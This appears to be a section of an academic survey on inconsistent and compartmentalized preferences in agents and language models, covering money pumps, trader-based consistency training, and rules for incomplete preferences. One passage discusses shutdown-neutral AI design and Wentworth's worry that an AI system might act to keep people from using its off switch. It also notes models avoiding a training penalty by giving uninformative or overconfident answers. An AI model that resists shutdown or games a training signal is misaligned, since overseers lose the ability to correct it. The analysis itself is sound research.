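The disagreement columns count only differences too large to attribute to chance. Qwen probably scores well in those columns because its answers varied more, which makes real differences harder to detect.

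The last column resembles the preference reversals in the experiments with P bets and $ bets. If a booking service used one kind of question to price rooms and the other to compare them, it might pay to change a reservation and then pay to change it back. But such reversals occurred for at most one pair in eight, and the errors for flights and apartments were small enough that an ordinary booking fee might remove a trader's profit. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people might have been just as inconsistent.

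Models are much more consistent when the format stays the same. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects. This task therefore gives little support to Simon Goldstein's argument that models are bound to choose in cycles. But the strength of a model's preference changed when the researchers moved an option within the list or added a third option that nobody should want. This affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

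Together, the two studies suggest that current models come close to having compartmentalized preferences in the strict sense: they rank options consistently within one format but value them differently in another. A trader would probably fail to exploit such a model by leading it through a cycle of investments, but might do better if able to buy in one format and sell in another.

A model's choices can also differ from the general principles it endorses. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then asked about particular cases. They measured how much the share of answers following a principle changed from the general questions to the cases. A drop from 90% to 50%, for example, is a change of 0.4. The change averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now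 old models. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1, the maximum, because it endorsed one principle in every general answer and followed the other in every case.

Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. In one general question, Gu and colleagues asked the model whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, they told the model that it was Peter and asked which of two women he liked. A model can think that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. The researchers had to put each question in a new conversation because a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stay consistent with it.

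The answer options also affect how well a model's stated values match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found a much stronger correlation between the two when models could give a neutral answer about their values. Without that option, a model has to pick a side even when it has no real preference. But when the models could also be neutral about particular cases, many answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the correlation fell to about zero or became negative. A large gap between stated values and choices may therefore show that a model has weak preferences, or none, about many of the things researchers ask it.

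### Training against a trader

If ordinary training doesn't compare a model's preferences across contexts, developers could add that comparison by having a trader look for disagreements. Researchers have tried this mainly with beliefs, where the laws of probability determine exactly which answers conflict.

The first step is to measure the conflict. Whether a Dutch book exists is a yes-or-no question, and the size of the loss means little by itself because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes, the bettor can multiply all the stakes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved this by fixing the rules of the market in which the trader bets. Their measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee under those rules. If a model gives an event a probability of *p* and gives its opposite *q*, the profit is

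−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues used that value as the threshold for failing a test. They applied ten such tests to models from 2024 and found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

They then built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions before answering, calculated how a trader would profit from the answers, and adjusted its forecast to remove the profit. This made it more consistent on the tests used for the corrections, but not on other tests, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

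Dragonevskiy made the trader part of the training by penalizing models for the profit it could make from them. The models had between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before this training, their probabilities were nearly consistent within one question format, but a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by betting across formats, or on both a claim and its negation. The penalty cut what the models lost on negations to about a hundredth of the earlier amount. The improvement carried over to a more complex kind of bet that the training hadn't used and, in a later experiment, to a new way of wording negations.

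However, half of the first training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. A model can easily avoid exploitation by this kind of trader, for instance by giving every claim and its negation a probability of one half. Dragonevskiy prevented this by also penalizing answers that didn't match the facts, and the models then became more consistent without losing accuracy on their tasks. But the largest model assigned near-certainty to most of its answers, which suggests that some of its consistency came from overconfidence.

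The two attempts may have turned out differently because only one changed the model's parameters. Paleka and colleagues adjusted only a model's answers, so the correction could not affect its answers to other questions. Dragonevskiy changed the parameters, which the model also uses to answer questions that the trader never asked. The two attempts also used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose.

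Developers could do something similar for preferences by having a trader offer a model the same goods in many simulated settings and subtracting the model's trading losses from its score. They would have to decide which goods count as the same in every setting, which the laws of probability don't determine. The training would directly push the model's prices to agree only for goods that the trader offered in more than one setting. Prices for other goods would come to agree only if the effect of the training spread to them through the model's parameters, as it did in some of the models that learned to write insecure code but not in others.

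## Whether preferences can stay separate without being exploited

An agent can also stop losing money without changing what it wants. The agent that values an hour of computing at 3 credits at work and at 5 at home could keep both rates and be more careful about which offers it accepts.

### Refusing offers, capping losses and dividing budgets

The simplest precaution is for the agent to trade only with people it has sought out. This stops other traders from starting a cycle, but the agent will also turn away someone selling hours for 2 credits, which is a bargain at either rate. Nor does the precaution prevent cycles that the agent starts itself. If it finds a buyer each morning who pays 3.10 credits, then finds a seller each evening who charges 4.90, it loses 1.80 credits a day.

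A narrower policy is to refuse any offer that looks good at one rate and bad at the other. The agent would then sell an hour only for more than 5 credits and buy one only for less than 3, so nobody could profit by buying from it and selling back. But to follow this policy, the agent has to know both its home rate and its work rate in both places.

An agent that protects itself by refusing offers must also keep refusing when it would rather trade. The professor could defeat even the version of the dean's scheme that starts with a fee by turning down every offer, but when the last offer comes, the professor would rather accept it.

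The agent could instead cap its losses, for example by refusing any trade in hours that would take its losses for the month above 5 credits. The trader would then take 1.80 credits from it twice but not a third time. The agent has to check the cap before each trade, not at the end of the month, because in Gustafsson's million-dollar money pump the victim pays the whole sum at once. It also has to distinguish losses from purchases. Paying 4.90 credits for an hour is a loss only if the agent has sold a similar hour for less, so it needs a count of hours and credits that covers both contexts.

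Dividing the budget takes less bookkeeping, because the agent doesn't have to compare its rates or remember its trades. Fully separate accounts remove the loss, as the earlier example showed. An agent that keeps a single stock of hours can still limit its spending at home to 10 credits a week, so it never loses more than that there. But it then can't take advantage of a week when hours are unusually cheap.

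### Remembering what one has turned down

A more selective method uses an agent's past refusals to limit its later choices. Philosophers have developed this method for agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

Suppose an agent looks after an archive and a garden. Let A be ten restored boxes of letters, A− nine restored boxes, and B a new flower bed. The agent prefers A to A−, but it doesn't rank either of them against B. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−.

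The agent starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. The agent may accept both swaps, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. It would then have nine boxes when it could have kept ten. Its preferences allow this result but don't force it. Gustafsson grants that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at B, and the exploiter will then have only swapped one thing for another.

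Elliott Thornley's rule makes a loss impossible. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. For example, an agent that has given up A for B won't then accept A−, which it likes less than A, but it can keep B.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent knows in advance what it will be offered, can reason backwards from the last offer, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw having to choose between two options worse than A would not have turned A down.

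An unforeseen event can leave the agent with no option that the rule allows. If the agent gives up A for B and a flood then destroys the flower bed, its only options may be A− and nothing. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. The rule therefore needs an exception for events that the agent couldn't have foreseen.

### One evening, two answers

The rule can also protect the agent with two exchange rates, if the agent counts one result as better than another only when the first is better at both rates. By this standard, 6 credits are better than an hour and an hour is better than 2 credits, but the agent doesn't rank an hour against 4 credits. Its preferences are now incomplete and contain no cycle.

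Suppose the agent has one hour and sells it at work for 3.10 credits. In the evening, a trader offers it an hour for 4.90. If it bought, it would have one hour and 1.80 fewer credits than it had in the morning. At either rate, that is worse than the position it gave up by selling. Under the rule, it refuses and ends the day with no hours and 3.10 more credits.

If the agent had instead refused to sell in the morning, it would still have its hour when the evening offer came. Buying would then leave it with two hours and 4.90 fewer credits, whereas selling in the morning would have left it with no hours and 3.10 more credits. Compared with the option it turned down, it would have two more hours and 8 fewer credits. The rule lets it buy because this is better at its home rate, though worse at its work rate.

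The agent's preferences are still separate, but its conduct in one context now depends on its history in the other. It answers the same offer in the same place differently depending on what happened at work, even though its tastes haven't changed. Someone who watched only its evenings might think it kept changing its mind about what an hour was worth. To follow the rule, the agent must also remember what happened in both contexts, so a chatbot couldn't follow it from one conversation to the next unless someone supplied a record.

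The rule has a drawback for an agent whose preferences are fully compartmentalized. At home, only the agent's home rate is active, and at that rate the evening purchase is worth 0.10 credits more than it costs. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent has one set of preferences throughout, even if that set has gaps. To follow the rule, the agent must either consult its work rate while at home, which makes its preferences less separate, or give up a small, visible gain because of a trade it has already made.

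### How far the guarantee extends

Petersen generalized this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers every plan it still finds acceptable and chooses one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. The earlier comparison only breaks ties, so the rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can use its preferences to force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. When chance plays no role, an agent is unexploitable as long as its preferences contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference. This holds even if the agent considers only one choice at a time. If it plans ahead using Petersen's rule, it is also opportunistic, and Petersen proves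 that this remains true when chance affects the results. The professor's preferences contain such a cycle, so these theorems don't apply to the professor.

Petersen also considers the worry that the rule might slowly fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, because every refusal restricts later choices. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, because it picked a direction arbitrarily and then kept going.

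John Wentworth, an AI researcher, replied that the mule's later behaviour is what matters for some purposes. Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI system that wouldn't resist being switched off. If a system has an exchange rate between finishing its work and staying switched on, it may be willing to give something up to keep people from using the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly requires that a system neither block a shutdown its user wants nor cause one its user doesn't want, and that its preferences about shutdown and about its other work not depend on each other. Wentworth worries that a system using Petersen's rule could start on a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then act to keep it that way. Petersen answered that the range of plans open to the system at the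 start still matters, because it shows which results the system leaves unranked.

The agent accepts no sure loss under either description, but the descriptions differ on whether its preferences have stayed separate. An observer who first saw the agent halfway through its plan might be unable to tell it from an agent that ranked every option.

Options that the agent never imagined can do more to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and then unexpectedly has to choose between A− and a third option that it can't compare with A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it take the third option, although it doesn't prefer it. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks everything within a class and nothing across classes, then at least one option from each class will stay open to it, however many surprises it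 meets. For example, an agent that could never compare boxes with flower beds would never have to decide whether its best result for the archive was better than its best result for the garden.

Hours and credits don't fall into such classes. The agent can't rank an hour against 4 credits, but it ranks 6 credits above both. Nearly anything that people trade for money is like this, because a large enough sum beats it and a small enough sum doesn't. Petersen's limit therefore covers only goods that the agent would never exchange, not goods that it prices differently in different contexts.

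### Gustafsson's case against sticking to a plan

All these rules let the past affect what an agent does now. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should consider only what it can still get, and has constructed a money pump that forces a loss on a cautious agent with incomplete preferences that thinks this way. Suppose the agent holds A, and that its uncertainty about A and B is large enough to survive a difference of £2 either way. It knows that it will receive four offers in turn, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

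1. Pay £1 and keep A.
2. Pay £2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay £1.

At the last offer, the agent could reasonably either keep A or take B minus £1. Refusing the third offer, B for free, therefore risks ending up with B minus £1, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. So a cautious agent would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A minus £2 and B, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with A minus £2, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A minus £1. So the cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays £1, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers.

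Thornley's rule prevents this. An agent that has turned down B won't take B minus £1, so it can refuse the third offer and be sure of ending up with A. An agent that has refused to pay £1 won't pay £2. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson accepts that this mild requirement to stick to plans would block the money pump, but sees no reason for the agent to obey it. When the last offer arrives, the agent can no longer get B without paying the £1 fee. It had planned to keep A rather than take B minus £1 only because B was better than B minus £1, and that comparison is no longer relevant to its choice.

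This shows at most that rationality doesn't *require* the agent to keep A. Keeping A isn't a mistake either, because the agent ranks neither option above the other. Whether it keeps A because of habit, training or an arbitrary rule, it loses nothing and acts against none of its preferences. Gustafsson is asking what a rational agent must do. To predict whether agents with gaps in their preferences will lose money, we only need to know that such a habit is possible and that an agent gives up little by having it.

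Cyclic preferences are harder to defend, because the professor really does prefer C to A when the last offer comes. To refuse it, the professor would need resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when one would choose differently without it. Gustafsson discusses several accounts of how this could work and rejects them all. If the professor acts against a preference that already takes everything into account, the choice is irrational. If adopting the plan changes the preference, so that the professor now ranks A first, the preferences are no longer cyclic, and the money-pump argument's conclusion stands. The professor might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that having made a decision is no reason to stick to it.

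Another view is that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that people who make plans can usually still break them. If an agent can bind itself, that is an extra option with its own price. For example, the agent with two rates might be able to lock its account every evening. A lock that costs 0.50 credits saves the agent 1.30, but if the lock costs 2, the agent does better to accept the loss to the trader. The value of such a device depends on how often a trader calls.

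### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Two people would follow the policy of selling hours above 5 credits and buying them below 3 if they shared a stock of hours, one valued an hour at 3 credits and the other at 5, and they had to agree on every trade. Wentworth (2019) made this into a general model in *Why Subagents?*. Suppose one member of a committee wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. They will keep whichever topping they already have. Nobody can get them to pay for a series of trades that leads back to where they started, because each member vetoes any trade that would make them worse off.

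Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycle and the committee has enough members. The model also fits agents whose choices depend on how they arrived where they are. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states, and the traveller never has the chance to exchange one for the other. Wentworth's main example is financial markets. The trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, and two markets can have the same prices but different divisions of wealth.

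The vetoes that protect the committee from exploitation also make it miss opportunities. In Petersen's terms, it is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Suppose someone offers to buy an hour from the pair for 4 credits in the morning, and someone else offers to sell them an hour for 3.50 in the evening. The member who values an hour at 5 vetoes the sale, and the member who values it at 3 vetoes the purchase. If they had accepted both offers, they would have ended up with the same number of hours and half a credit more.

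### Contracts between the members

In 2023, Wentworth reconsidered. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would gain by making contracts with each other until the whole group acted on a single utility function. They illustrate this with their own tastes in pizza, somewhat exaggerated:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
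| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose they expect 100 evenings on which they could swap mushroom for anchovy, and 200 on which they could swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to stop vetoing the first kind of swap. In exchange, David agrees to toss a coin once, and to stop vetoing the second kind if it lands heads. On average, they gain 100 anchovy pizzas from the first kind of swap and lose 100 through the second, so the deal replaces 100 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. This is worth 100 points to each of them. They need the coin toss because David would lose too many anchovy pizzas if he gave up his veto for certain.

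Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members could keep gaining from contracts like this as long as their joint preferences had gaps of the same kind. When no such contract remained, the group would be maximizing one utility function. Similarly, the two people with the shared hours could agree to sell at any price above 3.75 and buy at any price below it. They would then have accepted both offers they had vetoed. Any cutoff between 3.50 and 4 would have had the same effect, although they would disagree about which to choose.

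The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell state. The members must expect roughly the same offers. If David thought there would be 600 evenings with anchovy and John thought there would be 50, they might find no odds that suited both, though they could perhaps add a bet on who was right. The contract may also have to change as the members learn more. And the members must reach an agreement, although each would like a larger share of the gain.

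The members must also be oddly short-sighted, ignoring later offers when they trade but considering them when they sign the contract. Thornley objects that members who planned ahead wouldn't need the contract. If they knew they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they would both approve the pair of swaps, and could leave pepperoni and anchovy unranked in every other situation. If they didn't know about the second swap, they wouldn't notice that they had missed anything and would have no reason to change.

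This objection works when the offers come in a known sequence. It works less well in the example with 300 evenings, where each evening brings a single offer rather than a pair of swaps, so the members gain only by agreeing on a policy in advance. A committee that used Petersen's rule to choose among whole policies would also reject always using the veto, because the contract is better for both members. It might then behave much as Wentworth and Lorell predict, without having decided that pepperoni is better than anchovy.

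Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their assumption fits cases in which a designer with foresight creates an agent without it. The designer could be a developer or a training process. Thornley accepts that filling the gaps in such an agent's preferences can help it, but only if the designer expects some sequences of offers more than others. Suppose that half the time, choosing A means missing a better version of A that was available only through B, and the other half, choosing B means missing a better version of B that was available only through A. The agent will miss an improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B, or tosses a coin.

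Markets provide a partial test. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if traders in a market could all gain from such contracts, a third party could arrange them and charge a fee. But most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximizer. If they are right, either the gains are smaller than the cost of arranging the contracts, or people are missing a chance to make a great deal of money.

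### Compartments that are never active together

David and John can meet to sign a contract, but an agent's preferences at work and at home may never be active at the same time, which makes each step of a contract harder.

Suppose the agent would do better overall by using a rate of 4 both at work and at home. At work in the morning, it would have to refuse a buyer who offered 3.50 for an hour, although it values the hour at only 3, and trust itself to show the same restraint at home. In the evening, it would have to refuse a seller who asked for 4.50, although it values an hour at 5. By then it has already accepted or refused the morning's offer, and refusing the seller can't change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the added difficulty that the two sides, the agent at work and the agent at home, never meet.

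If the agent moves between the contexts every day, repetition could replace a contract. Each evening it could write itself a note listing what it had bought and for how much, and it could use the rate of 4 at work only if it had used that rate at home the day before. It would have to trust its notes and care about future days. A model that chooses separately in many conversations has neither the notes nor the concern for the future by default. What Simon Goldstein calls an "agent of the context" exists for one conversation, so it will never see whether another such agent reciprocates.

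The contract must also produce a gain. If the contexts share an account and the agent cares about the total in both, the contract saves it 1 credit whenever a buyer at work offers 3.50 and a seller at home asks for 4.50. If each context has its own account, and the agent cares only about the account of the context it is in, it could still gain in both by exchanging hours for credits directly between them. If the contexts share nothing and can exchange nothing, as with favours owed by colleagues and goodwill at home, no contract could help, and the preferences can stay separate indefinitely.

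The developer or owner is therefore the party most likely to make separate compartments trade at the same rate. An owner who pays for the losses in both contexts can see both sets of trades and can impose a rate of 4 without either compartment's consent. But the owner could also impose a spending limit or a record of past trades, and would have no reason to prefer a single rate if one of these cost less.

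### Whether a small inconsistency spreads

So far the inconsistency has concerned only hours of computing. Katja Grace argues that it may be hard to confine an inconsistency to one good when the agent prices many goods in the same currency. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If they value a loaf of bread at $2, it is worth two apples at the first rate and one at the second, so the inconsistency extends to bread. By combining the two rates, the person can move from any quantity of apples and money to any other through trades they regard as neutral.

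The agent with two rates seems in the same position. If an hour is worth 3 credits and also 5, then 3 credits are worth as much as 5, so 2 credits are worth nothing. A book that costs 2 credits is then free, and repeating the step often enough makes everything else free too. Grace compares this to logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. But Grace notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem indifferent between everything, and suspects that an inconsistency may sometimes stay within a limited region.

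One way to limit the effects of the inconsistency is to keep the two rates in separate contexts. The argument that the book is free needs both rates, and the agent never uses both at once. At work it values an hour at 3 credits and a book at 2, and nothing it believes there implies that the book is free. Nothing it believes at home implies this either. Within each context, its judgements are as consistent as those of an agent with a single rate.

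An agent's inconsistent prices for hours can reduce what it has to spend on other things, even if the inconsistency doesn't spread to its other prices. Someone who takes 1.80 credits a day from the agent will have taken 90 after fifty days. Because the agent buys everything with the same currency, it can no longer spend those credits on books, although it never priced books inconsistently. A separate budget for hours would protect the money for books.

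### Which preference to change

An agent that discovers its losses might still decide to become consistent, but Grace doubts that it can work out how from the losses. Each trade was an improvement by the standard the agent used at the time, and Grace asks why the agent should change because of the overall loss while ignoring those improvements. If its values are so confused that it can justify any price, it can justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent.

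An agent that decides to close the gap could raise its work rate to 5, lower its home rate to 3, or set both to the same rate in between. Any of these would stop the trader, but they affect honest deals differently. With a rate of 5 at work, the agent would refuse a buyer who offered 4.50, and so miss a gain of 1.50 by its old work rate. With a rate of 3 at home, it would refuse a seller who asked for 3.50, and miss the same gain by its old home rate. The agent can learn the size of the gap from the trader's profit, but not where in it the right price lies. To find that price, it needs some further aim, such as a project it wants to finish, which can show what an hour is worth.

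The agent may also have reason to leave its preferences alone, as the professor did in Bales's example of the consistent deputy. Suppose the agent with two rates could build a successor that values an hour at 4 everywhere. Judged by the work rate, the successor would lose 0.90 each time it bought an hour for 3.90. If it made three such purchases a month and a trader would have called only once in that time, it would lose 2.70 to save 1.80.

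But the agent with two rates differs from the professor. No consistent deputy could share all three of the professor's preferences, whereas the agent's preferences are consistent within each context. At work, it can therefore design a consistent successor that it fully approves of, one that values an hour at 3 everywhere. At home, it would want a successor that values an hour at 5 everywhere. If the two contexts share an account and the agent cares about the whole account, it has a reason in each context to impose that context's rate on the other. The separation could then end the first time the agent has a chance to redesign itself in either context. To keep both rates, the agent would need a safeguard against its own redesigns, such as a rule that nobody may change either rate without approval in both contexts.
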